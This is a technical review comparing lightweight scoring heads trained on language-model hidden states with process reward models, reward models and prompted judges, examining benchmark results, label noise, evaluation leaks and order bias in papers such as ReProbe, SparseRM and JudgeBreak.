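DeepSeek-R1's labels matched the human labels on 95.3% of 17,067 steps from PRM800K. Ni and colleagues also labelled about 1,000 steps themselves, and agreement across six test sets ranged from 87% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, to 99%. The 13% disagreement on ProofNet is large, given that DeepSeek-R1 labelled only 18% of Qwen3-8B's steps there as wrong.

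DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the labels treated as correct in testing. A head trained on its judgements can therefore gain accuracy by copying its mistakes and its definition of an error, which published PRMs cannot do. In the attention-and-logit version, however, the heads trained on Qwen3-8B's labels did slightly better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests that copying one particular judge is not the main source of accuracy. But both judges were given the same instructions, so all four heads learned the definition of an error that the test used.

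### Finding wrong steps

Ni and colleagues compared the heads with eight published PRMs. Skywork-PRM-1.5B and H4-Qwen2.5-PRM-1.5B have 1.5 billion parameters, and the other six have 7 or 8 billion. Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow models were trained on labels from repeated completions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest overall, combined repeated completions with a judge model's verdicts. Those for Universal-PRM-7B were made by using several prompts per label and checking solutions in reverse.

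All eight baseline PRMs score a step without writing out reasons. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes another type of PRM, which writes a rationale before giving its verdict on each step. The comparison does not cover this type, which spends extra computation on reasoning.

The tests cover three mathematics sets (MATH, GSM8K and ProofNet), three planning tasks (trips, meetings and calendars) and two question-answering sets (StrategyQA and ScienceQA). Each StrategyQA question requires several pieces of general knowledge, while ScienceQA contains school science questions. The heads were trained only on mathematics, so the planning and question-answering sets are out-of-domain. The table gives the average PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions.

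| Scorer | Training solutions | Mathematics | Planning and question answering | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | .129 | .368 | .278 |
| Policy's own probability | none | .174 | .418 | .326 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | unknown | .281 | .426 | .371 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 440,000 | .311 | .536 | .451 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 265,000 | .500 | .594 | .559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 before filtering | .514 | .595 | .565 |
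| ReProbe, attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 32,000 | .441 | .617 | .551 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, Qwen3-8B's labels | 32,000 | .461 | .618 | .559 |
| ReProbe, best head (hidden states) | 32,000 | .498 | .667 | .604 |

On mathematics, the best head trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by .016, too little to rank them. Only about 63 of the 1,056 steps in the GSM8K test are wrong. If each wrong step counts as an independent trial, the standard error is roughly .06 for a PR-AUC near .6 on that set and nearly .03 for the three-set average. The out-of-domain lead of .072 is harder to attribute to chance because those sets contain several thousand wrong steps.

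Most of that lead comes from planning. The project's web page, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), gives the hidden-state head .801 on planning, against .734 for the best PRM, and .467 against .383 on question answering. But .383 is the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on StrategyQA and ScienceQA. The RLHFlow model trained on DeepSeek's completions scored .390 and .518 on those sets, an average of .454, which reduces the head's lead on question answering to .013.

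Artem Shelmanov, one of the project's leaders, attributes the ability of a head trained on mathematics to work on travel plans to confidence, which he calls "more or less universal across domains" in MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026). If he is right, the head must extract far more information than the usual confidence measures do. One such measure, the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to its own steps, gave a PR-AUC of .572 on planning, compared with .533 for random scores.

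A simpler explanation is that the test still resembled the head's training data after the subject changed. It used the same policy, one-line format and labelling instructions, while the PRMs had learned from other models' solutions. The strongest PRMs also had an older backbone specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math, while the head used the internal states of the newer, general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Ni and colleagues ran no control like the fine-tuned Eurus in the SWIFT comparison, so their results cannot separate the effect of the head's design from the effects of its data and backbone.

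Two choices during development may also have raised the head's scores slightly. Ni and colleagues picked the best checkpoint (the saved state of a head during training) using a tenth of the training data and 200 samples from GSM8K, ScienceQA and StrategyQA, so the question-answering results are not entirely out-of-domain, though the planning results still are. The ReProbe code release also includes a search over training settings, which by default maximises the average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on evaluation sets that include GSM8K, ProofNet and MATH. If the published settings came from that search, the mathematics scores would be somewhat inflated.

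The best of the four heads was also chosen after the results were known. The attention-and-logit heads average .551 and .559, just below the best PRM, so the overall lead depends on using hidden states. A new project would still have good reason to use hidden states, because a hidden-state head took about 4 hours of GPU time to train and an attention-and-logit head took about 32. Training on attention weights is slower because extracting them rules out the fastest ways of computing attention.

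### Choosing among finished answers

For best-of-N selection, Qwen3-8B wrote 10 responses to each mathematics or question-answering problem and 5 to each planning problem. The next table compares the scorers' accuracy with that of a single response (pass@1) and with the share of problems for which at least one response was correct (pass@N), which is the highest accuracy any scorer could reach. All figures are percentages. The table includes majority voting only where answers are easy to count.

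| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | Trips | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response (pass@1) | 95.6 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 8.1 | 59.8 |
| Majority voting | 97.6 | 86.6 | 92.5 | not given | not given |
| Fewest steps | 95.1 | 85.9 | 96.3 | 23.4 | 61.9 |
| Highest probability | 96.2 | 84.1 | 96.0 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.8 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 7.2 | 61.5 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, Qwen3-8B's labels | 97.5 | 88.6 | 97.1 | 9.4 | 62.3 |
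| ReProbe, attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 97.8 | 88.6 | 96.9 | 17.2 | 62.8 |
| At least one correct (pass@N) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 36.2 | 75.8 |

The published pass@N averages, 56.1% out-of-domain and 72.1% overall, do not match the eight results behind them, which average 62.1% out-of-domain and 75.8% overall. With the corrected pass@N as the ceiling, the head trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels gains 3 of a possible 16 points over a single response.

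That head beats every PRM overall, but barely beats picking the response with the highest probability under Qwen3-8B. Even picking the response with the fewest steps does better than the best PRM. Majority voting is almost as accurate as the head on GSM8K and 2 points worse on StrategyQA. On ScienceQA, the head beats voting by 4.4 points, but the fewest-steps rule gets most of that gain.

Trip planning explains much of this pattern. Summed over the eight sets, the DeepSeek-labelled head leads Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 11 percentage points, 10 of which come from trip planning. Without trip planning, their averages differ by about 0.1 points. Short trip plans seem to be correct more often, since the fewest-steps rule does best on that set. The head's lowest-step rule also favours short responses, as does the highest-probability rule, because each token multiplies the total by a number below one.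 Some of the head's gain on trip planning may come from favouring short responses rather than recognising errors.

Using a larger policy helped more than any scorer did. A single response from Qwen3-14B averaged 67.3%, while the head's choice among several Qwen3-8B responses averaged 62.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from trip and calendar planning. On MATH, GSM8K and ProofNet, the head brought Qwen3-8B roughly level with Qwen3-14B.

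The ranking of the heads also changes with the task. Ni and colleagues report 62.3% for a hidden-state head in best-of-N selection, half a point less than the attention-and-logit head, which was the worst at finding wrong steps. The difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that better error detection led to better selection. One reason could be that PR-AUC pools steps from all questions, so a head can score higher just by detecting hard questions.

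### Scoring during generation

A step score can also guide a response while the policy is still generating it. Beam search keeps several partial solutions, samples possible next steps for each, and retains the highest-scoring ones. Ni and colleagues kept five partial solutions with five continuations each, and report the following accuracies (%) for Qwen3-8B.

| Test sets | One response | Beam search, best PRM | Beam search, ReProbe |
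|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.4 | 88.5 | 93.7 |
| Planning | 12.4 | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| StrategyQA | 86.8 | 91.2 | 96.7 |

These margins of 4 to 6 points are the head's best results in practical use. On planning, though, most of the improvement comes from the search itself, since the PRM achieves 36 of the 40 points. MATH is an exception to the general gain, because beam search with any scorer, including the head, scores below the 92.4% that Qwen3-8B gets with one response.

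An earlier experiment shows that results depend heavily on how the system samples steps. Ni and colleagues generated five candidates for each step and continued only from the highest-scoring one. The strongest head averaged 49.9% and the strongest PRM 48.8%, both below the 59.8% average for a single ordinary response. They had set the temperature, which controls how often the policy picks unlikely tokens, to 1.5 to make the candidates more varied. Many candidates were probably so poor that choosing the best of five could not make up for it.

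### Other policies

The head's advantage does not hold for every policy. Ni and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B in their native thinking mode, where the policy reasons at length without the one-line format. They treated each sentence as a step and replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the external judge with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

On Qwen3-32B, the best PRM has a higher average PR-AUC than the small head, .613 to .585. The head looks better on Ni and colleagues' project page, where it leads on MATH (.676 to .668) and planning (.728 to .677) and is slightly behind on question answering. MATH is the only mathematics benchmark shown there, so the PRM's overall lead presumably comes from GSM8K and ProofNet. That lead weakens the idea that a stronger policy makes a small head more competitive, but one 32-billion-parameter policy is not enough to establish a trend.

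With Qwen3-1.7B, the error-detection result is reversed. The head scores .417 on MATH against .248 for the best PRM, and it also leads on planning and question answering. But it is worse than the best PRM at choosing answers. In best-of-10 selection it averages 60.6%, the same as the highest-probability rule, while the best PRM gets 63.0%.

On Microsoft's Phi-4, the hidden-state head averaged .497 and the best process reward model (PRM) averaged .474. An attention-and-logit head trained on Qwen3-8B's labels scored .448, slightly below the two best PRMs. Using this head to select the best of 10 responses raised accuracy on MATH to 95.9%, from 90.5% for a single response, but did not raise it on either question-answering set. Picking the most probable response raised accuracy on those two sets by 1.1 and 2.3 points.

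### How much the transformer layer adds

To test whether the head needs its transformer layer and its averaging, Ni and colleagues trained two simpler versions for Qwen3-8B. One kept the transformer layer but scored individual tokens instead of averaging over a step first. The other was a linear head that also scored individual tokens. The table shows the full head's PR-AUC and how much it changes with each simpler version.

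| Test sets | Full head | Transformer on single tokens | Linear head on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | .488 | −.055 | −.070 |
| Trips | .793 | −.129 | −.157 |
| Meetings | .817 | −.070 | −.224 |
| Calendar | .789 | −.017 | −.422 |
| StrategyQA | .344 | −.021 | +.011 |
| ScienceQA | .450 | −.075 | +.009 |
| All eight sets | .582 | −.060 | −.124 |

On mathematics, the linear head does almost as well as the transformer when both score single tokens, so most of the full head's advantage comes from working with whole steps. On question answering, the linear head is slightly better than the full head. The transformer matters most for calendar planning, where the linear head's PR-AUC falls to .367, below the .486 of random scores. Apparently, some feature of the hidden states that indicates an error in mathematics indicates correctness in calendar planning.

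Parameter count does seem to matter for transfer, but the evidence comes largely from one test set. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the project page of Ni and colleagues reports different averages (.604, .580 and .509) for what appear to be the same three designs. By those figures, using the linear head lowers the average by .095 instead of .124, and scoring single tokens lowers it by only .024. No version combines a linear head with averaging over a step. That combination would be the closest equivalent of SWIFT and the clearest test of whether the extra 9 million weights are necessary.

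### Combining a head with a PRM

A PRM scores the text and the head scores the computation that produced it, so the two might make different mistakes. Ni and colleagues tested this by combining the two scores in a weighted sum, with weights fitted by logistic regression on 200 training questions. Adding the head to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K raised PR-AUC from .586 to .613 on MATH, from .613 to .674 on GSM8K and from .301 to .318 on ProofNet. Adding it to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B raised PR-AUC by .042, .008 and .017, respectively.

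All six combinations improved on the PRM, which is stronger evidence than any single gain, but they share the same three test sets, so the results are not independent. It is unclear which head Ni and colleagues used, because the row labelled as the DeepSeek-R1 head contains the scores of the head trained on Qwen3-8B's labels. Combining scorers loses the saving in computation, as it does with SWIFT.

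A cascade is meant to keep some of that saving by scoring steps with the head first and sending only the uncertain ones to the PRM. With the threshold at 0.1, a cascade of a hidden-state head and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K reached a PR-AUC of .601 on MATH, against .514 for the head and .585 for the PRM. On ProofNet it matched the PRM, at .303 against .301. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because a value of 0.3 lowered the ProofNet result to .234, worse than either scorer alone. This may be because PR-AUC ranks all steps together, while a score of 0.4 from the head need not mean the same as 0.4 from the PRM.

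The cascade also saves a smaller share of compute than the share of steps the PRM no longer scores. To score the last step of a solution, a PRM has to process the question and all the earlier steps too. Scoring only the last step therefore takes about as much compute as scoring the whole solution, unless the PRM has already processed part of it.

### Running time and labelling cost

Ni and colleagues timed the scorers on 500 MATH samples, processed one at a time. The heads took 13 or 14 seconds. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B took 34 seconds and Math-Shepherd took 5 minutes 51 seconds, which gives the reported speed-up of 2.6 to 25 times. That range covers only the larger PRMs. Of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, Skywork-PRM-1.5B took 17 seconds and the other took 8 minutes 20 seconds, longer than any of the models five times its size. Differences that large between models of equal size must come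 mainly from how their code runs. The fastest PRMs are therefore a better baseline for measuring the head's own advantage, and the speed-up over them is less than 3 times.

The 13-second timing must cover scoring alone, because Qwen3-8B could not have written 500 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or some 100,000 tokens, one at a time in 13 seconds. MBZUAI, the university where Shelmanov works, and the project page both describe the speed-up as one in beam search. A full beam search would speed up by less, because the policy still has to write every candidate step.

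Ni and colleagues give two costs for labelling the 32,000 training solutions with DeepSeek-R1: about $200 per policy (0.6 cents per solution) in one passage, and more than $2,000 (over 6 cents) in another. Their test budget allows a rough check. They spent about $300 on labels for all eight test sets, which contain about 4,600 solutions with step labels across Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. At 6 cents each, those solutions alone would cost about $280, leaving almost nothing for grading the thousands of best-of-N candidates. At 0.6 cents, they would cost $28. The lower figure fits better, though the two kinds of grading may not cost the same. Labelling with Qwen3-8B avoids the fee and requires only computing time.

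Fewer solutions can be enough to train a useful head if the questions vary. With 6,000 solutions to 2,000 questions, an attention-and-logit head averaged .507 when Ni and colleagues chose the questions to be as different as possible, and .461 when they chose similar ones. More data still improved some results, and the same type of head reached .551 with all 32,000 solutions.

Like SWIFT, ReProbe needs a new head for each policy, whereas a PRM can score text from any policy without retraining. Ni and colleagues suggest that one team could train a head for a widely used open model and share it. Fine-tuning the policy may require adapting or retraining the head, a case they leave to future work.

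## Preference judgement: heads against reward models and prompted judges

There is no answer key for which of two stories is better written or which of two replies is more helpful, whereas a program can mark the answer to a GSM8K problem. Each preference label records one person's choice, and another person might have chosen differently. Heads trained on these labels often beat both published reward models and prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models asked which response is better. In the comparison with the largest margins, though, apparently only the heads were trained on labels from the same source as the test. When the heads and reward models had the same labels, the results were much closer.

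### What noisy labels do to a comparison

Suppose a scorer picks the truly better response with probability $a$, and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured pairwise accuracy is then

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e),$$

because it also gets credit for choosing the worse response when the label is wrong. If the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study, who agreed with one another 73% of the time, all erred independently and equally often, each made the wrong choice about 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Against labels of that quality, even a perfect scorer would measure only 84%, and scorers with true accuracies of 70% and 80% would measure about 64% and 70%. Noise therefore lowers every result and narrows the gaps between scorers, which can make a small head look closer to a large model than it is.

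Accuracy on real human votes is often this low. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, a 2024 benchmark paper, reports 63.4% on English prompts for the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model and 63.1% for the 20-billion version. Nemotron-4-340B, nearly 50 times the size of the smaller InternLM2 model, scored 61.6%. Combined verdicts from several prompted judges reached 69% to 70%. Even among complete reward models, greater size alone evidently doesn't ensure closer agreement with people.

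Baselines can be even weaker on creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models averaged 58.2% on pairs of texts that differ in literary quality, and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy varied widely between models and genres. The best reward model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 was right on 72.0% of the poetry pairs but only 21.7% of the scriptwriting pairs. A new scorer could therefore beat the average reward model by 20 points and still be less accurate than an existing one.

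Training on labels from the same source as the test helps large models as well as small heads. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected people's preferences between stories on Reddit and kept 2,480 pairs for testing. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human choice 73% of the time, while reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the collection reached 78%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain is too large to be chance.

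### Extracting more than a judge's verdict

A prompted judge needs no labels, but its written verdict discards information. For example, a judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 gives many of them the same whole number. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes three ways to get a finer score from the same model. The first averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The second uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. The third trains a head on the hidden state at the point where the rating would appear. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trains heads on contrasting pairs, using the difference between the model's hidden states for the two possible answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also looks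 for preference signals beyond the final verdict.

The broadest test of such heads is *JudgeBreak* (2026), which covers 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summarisation, safety and 10 languages. Linear heads on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% pairwise accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or zero-shot GPT-5.4 judge (prompted without examples). The heads won only 43 of the 95 settings, so their 8-point average lead means that they gained far more where they won than they lost elsewhere.

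The largest margin was on creative writing annotated by experts. The heads reached 96% on individual dimensions of quality, while reward models scored between 11% and 15%, preferring the worse text on all 14 dimensions. These reward models could tell most of the pairs apart but ranked them in the opposite order from the experts, which a handful of labels would have been enough to discover. Reversing all their verdicts would have given 85% to 89%, cutting the gap from more than 80 points to between 7 and 11.

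Ten settings with gaps of 80 points would also be enough to account for the heads' entire average lead, provided that GPT-5.4 failed on them too. An average lead of 8 points across 95 settings totals 760 points, and those ten settings would contribute 800.

The heads use the layer that scored best on average in cross-validation, which divides the labelled pairs into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every part has served as the test. This requires labels for the task at hand, so the heads must have learned from data close to the test. *JudgeBreak* attributes the reward models' failures to training data that taught them a narrow idea of quality, which implies that they had not trained on the same labels. On specialised texts such as academic reviews and advertising copy, where that difference should matter most, the heads lead by 85% to 57%.

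The closest control with equal labels is a GPT-5.4 judge whose prompt was found by automatic search with DSPy, a programming framework for language models. It narrowed the gap on some tasks but trailed on the hardest creative and specialised texts, and its verdicts still depended on which response came first.

Choosing the layer raised the heads' accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as their lead over the best external judge. The best layer differed between model architectures, so the search has to be repeated for each new backbone. If the same pairs were used to choose the layer and to measure the reported accuracy, some of that gain would come from picking a layer that scored well by chance.

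A linear head on one layer of Qwen3-32B needs only about 5,000 weights, but its hidden states come from a backbone of 32 billion parameters, more than twice the size of any 7- to 13-billion-parameter reward model. The abstract of *JudgeBreak* does not name the reward models or give their sizes, so the 8-point lead is evidence that matched labels and a capable backbone help, but not that a small scorer does. No method scored above 57% where annotators disagreed, which was the case on PRISM, a set of preferences from people in many countries, and on the creativity criteria of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of responses. By the formula above, a perfect scorer would also get 57% if 43% of the labels were wrong.

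### SparseRM and its baselines on the same thousand labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, gave the head and its larger rivals the same training data. Their scorer uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that someone has already trained to break a hidden state $z$ into a weighted sum of many fixed directions $d_j$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad z \approx \sum_j f_j d_j + b_d.$$

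ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps nearly all the weights $f_j$ at zero for any one text. Researchers use these networks because individual directions often correspond to recognisable features.

To build the scorer, Liu and colleagues counted how often each direction was active on preferred and on rejected responses. They kept the 128 directions that most favoured the preferred responses and the 128 that most favoured the rejected ones. For a new response, the scorer multiplies the last token's hidden state by each of these 256 directions and passes the results through a hidden layer of 512 units. That takes

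$$256 \times 512 + 512 + 512 + 1 = 132{,}097$$

trained weights, or about 0.13 million. The count excludes the 256 directions themselves, which are another 0.9 million stored numbers on Gemma-2-9B, although the labels determined which ones to keep.

The four baselines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train between 39 and 108 million weights. Two output a score, and the other two, GRAM and JudgeLM, generate text. Every method trained on about 1,000 labelled examples from each of three datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming concern safety, and the TruthfulQA pairs contrast true answers with common misconceptions. With Gemma-2-9B as the backbone, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on TruthfulQA, beat most baselines on the other two datasets and was roughly level with GRAM overall.

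This is good evidence that a head can match a partly retrained backbone when labels are scarce. But the tests are easier than most preference judgements. SparseRM scored between 90% and 94%, far above the 60% to 70% typical for votes on chat responses, probably because people agree more about which answer is unsafe or false than about which is more pleasant to read. With around 1,000 test pairs, each result has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so a difference of a point or two doesn't show which scorer is better.

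The sparse autoencoder itself adds little accuracy. The next table shows pairwise accuracy (%) on Gemma-2-9B for different inputs to the head.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Hidden state projected on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Hidden state projected on the selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
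| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

A head on the whole hidden state does as well as SparseRM or slightly better, and using random directions lowers accuracy by at most 2.9 points. Most of the usable information seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any sample of it is enough.

The choice of loss mattered more. SparseRM's loss penalises a pair unless the preferred response scores higher by a set margin. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy, which treats each response as good or bad on its own, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. A similar change moved SWIFT's average on MATH by only half a point. The loss probably matters less in mathematics because an answer is right or wrong on its own, whereas a rejected response in a preference pair may be good but worse than the preferred one.

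Liu and colleagues also used the scorers to filter training data. The policy wrote pairs of responses, the scorer discarded any pair in which the supposedly better response scored lower, and the policy trained on the rest. After five rounds on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on SafeRLHF was 78.1% with no filter, 78.7% with the head on the whole hidden state and 79.9% with SparseRM. They conclude that the selected directions generalise better to the policy's own responses, which differ from the training pairs. However, the 1.2-point difference between SparseRM and the whole-state head is less than one standard error on 1,000 test pairs, and the differences on Red-Teaming and TruthfulQA, though in the same direction, are less than a point each.

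### Stored embeddings and simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of the labels, which shows when a small head stops being enough. They took prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, rather than the human choices, as the truth and simulated annotators who were wrong about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the time. These annotators made more errors when the two replies had similar scores. Training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 pairs.

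The small scorers used stored embeddings from Gemma-2B. One baseline was a reward model built on GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model. The other was a reward model built on Gemma-2B with LoRA. The comparison with the second baseline is more useful because it shares a backbone with the scorers.

The small scorers beat GPT-2 throughout. They matched the Gemma-2B reward model on harmlessness and did at least as well when labels were few or very noisy. On helpfulness, the Gemma-2B model was more accurate, and it gained more from additional and cleaner labels. A head's few weights limit how many wrong labels it can memorise, but also how much it can gain from good ones. SparseRM tied with the LoRA baselines at around 1,000 labels, where this pattern would favour the head, so the tie may not hold with 50,000. However, the experiment with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B measures agreement with another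 reward model, and real people's errors may be less regular than the simulated ones.

Training a small neural network on 10,000 samples took 28 seconds on a CPU, not counting the time to compute the embeddings it uses as input. Training the Gemma-2B reward model on the same number of samples took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. Because the small models train so quickly, Sun and colleagues could train and test 12,000 of them in under a day without a GPU, enough to measure how much results vary between training runs.

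### Steering a model with a few examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) requires far fewer labels, at most 130 for each group of tasks. The method trains no scoring head. It uses the language model's attention heads, which are parallel units inside each layer and are unrelated to scoring heads. It runs the labelled examples through the model with a question, such as whether the response meets the criterion, and averages each attention head's output at the last token. A 600-step search then selects the attention heads most useful for the task. To score a new response, the method replaces the outputs of those heads with the stored averages and takes the probability that the model answers "Yes".

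The main test was RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs that developers also use to test complete reward models of all sizes. The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images, and for GPT-4o.

| Method | Safety | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Prompted, 8 examples | 80.0 | 87.7 | 61.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
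| LoRA, 130 examples | 77.5 | 92.4 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Steered, 12 examples | 74.3 | 93.9 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| Steered, 130 examples | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 85.7 | 94.7 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

Steering beats LoRA by 3.6 points on the same number of examples, and most of the gain comes from reasoning. It does not help with hard chat, where the worse response is meant to look attractive. Since 12 examples work nearly as well as 130, they may teach the model the form of the task more than what people prefer. The steered model remains 10 points behind GPT-4o. The baselines include no reward model trained on a large preference dataset, so the result does not show whether steering can replace one.

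The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a test of whether superficial features mislead scorers. Each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one that GPT-4o-mini has rewritten to be longer, more structured or more positive in tone. On the length pairs, the prompted Qwen model was right only 1.4% of the time and GPT-4o 3.9%. Steering with 80 examples raised Qwen's accuracy to 78.4%.

The improvement is real, but the scorer may not be judging correctness. The wrong answer is the one made longer, so always picking the shorter response should be right nearly every time. As with the inverted reward models in *JudgeBreak*, the examples may have taught the scorer whether to reward or penalise a feature it already tracked. A fairer test would include pairs in which the longer answer is correct.

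### How 95% became 65%

These comparisons all depend on the evaluation measuring preference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes in unusual detail an evaluation that did not. The backbone is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, and the data are the human choices in HH-RLHF. The first version of the paper reported that an evaluator with 4.7 million trained parameters picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and a linear head 84.5%. The third version, dated November 2026, gives 64.7% and 61.5%.

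The evaluator's error came from the order of the replies. It takes in both replies and outputs a score $s(A,B)$, which is positive if it prefers $A$, the one in first place. Nothing in its design forces the score to change sign when the replies swap places. Kirin therefore splits the score for a chosen reply $c$ and a rejected reply $r$ into two parts:

$$\text{content} = \tfrac12\big[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac12\big[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\big].$$

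The first version shuffled the order of the replies in training but always put the preferred reply first in the test, where its accuracy was 94.9%. With the preferred reply second, accuracy on the same pairs fell to 19.2%. In about three quarters of the pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first. The part of the score that depends on order averaged +1.26. If the part that depends on content is −0.5, which favours the rejected reply, the total is still 0.76 and the test counts the pair as correct. The 64.7% figure is based only on the content part.

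The first version checked for this by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, so the check could not detect the problem. The effect on the choice of checkpoint was worse, as the results after each pass through the training data show.

| Training pass | First version's accuracy (%) | Both orders averaged (%) | Mean order part |
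|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3 | 63.7 | +0.53 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 64.7 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 65.0 | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 65.3 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4 | 65.3 | −0.12 |

Accuracy barely changed after the first pass. The first version presented the second pass as the peak and credited the training schedule with stopping there, but that checkpoint had the strongest bias. A model that scores each response separately, as SWIFT and SparseRM do, cannot have this bias.

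The linear head's 84.5% had a different cause. For every pair, the dataset contained the difference between the two hidden states, $\Delta$, and its reverse, $-\Delta$, with opposite labels. The first version split these rows at random, so one was often in the training set and the other in the test set. Since $w\cdot(-\Delta) = -\,w\cdot\Delta$, a linear head that has learned one row also gets the other right.

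The same kind of leak made another head look much worse than it was. That head labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. The partner came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, so the head tended to mislabel the test reply. Its accuracy was 21.75%, well below chance, and the first version presented this as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. After Kirin kept each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 54.9%.

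Truncation made the result in the paper's second version too low. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the final reply, but the software cut long conversations at 384 tokens and discarded the end. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, this removed everything that differed, and another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. The head gave all 649 pairs a score of exactly zero, which the test counted as an error. Counting them as half right, as for a coin toss, raises the second version's result from 56.5% to 60.6%. The 61.5% comes from cutting the beginning of long conversations instead, which keeps the replies, and using hidden states from the last of the four runs through the layers.

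A weak but real signal remains. Picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, nearly 10 points below the linear head. A small non-linear network that scores each reply separately reaches 64.9% on the same pairs, 3.3 points above the linear head, although about a point of that gain comes from a difference in their inputs. A network that considers both replies together adds another 0.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4). Replacing the linear head's 2,048 weights with a larger non-linear head therefore adds a few points at most on this backbone.

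The first version also claimed that its evaluator was more accurate than trained reward models, which it said were 72% to 75% accurate. Kirin has withdrawn the claim. If the cited range is right, the corrected evaluator is 7 to 10 points behind those models instead of 20 or more ahead. Part of that gap may be due to the size of Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter backbone and part to leaving it frozen. Separating the two effects would require training all of Ouro as a reward model on the same pairs.

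## The frozen backbone: what it supplies and what training it would add

Most comparisons in the earlier sections changed the backbone and the scorer at the same time. The fine-tuned Eurus control ran on a different model from the one whose hidden states SWIFT used, and the heads in *JudgeBreak* had a backbone of 32 billion parameters. To measure how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone, an experiment has to keep the backbone and labels the same and change only which weights are trained. Two papers from 2026 come close to this design. In them, training the backbone raised average accuracy by roughly 5 to 11 points over a frozen backbone with a head trained on the same labels, but the frozen backbone was more accurate when the training recipe did not work.

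### What a linear head can and cannot rank

A linear head gives a response with hidden state $h$ the score $w\cdot h$, where $w$ is its list of weights. For a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, the difference in score is

$$w\cdot h_c - w\cdot h_r = w\cdot d,\qquad d = h_c - h_r,$$

and the head ranks the pair correctly if $w\cdot d$ is positive. Suppose that $d$ is (1, 0) for one pair and (−1, 0) for another. Any $w$ that ranks one of these pairs correctly ranks the other wrongly, and more labels cannot change that. A non-linear head might separate the two pairs, and training the backbone could move the hidden states themselves. But if a frozen backbone gives two responses the same hidden state, no head of any size can tell them apart.

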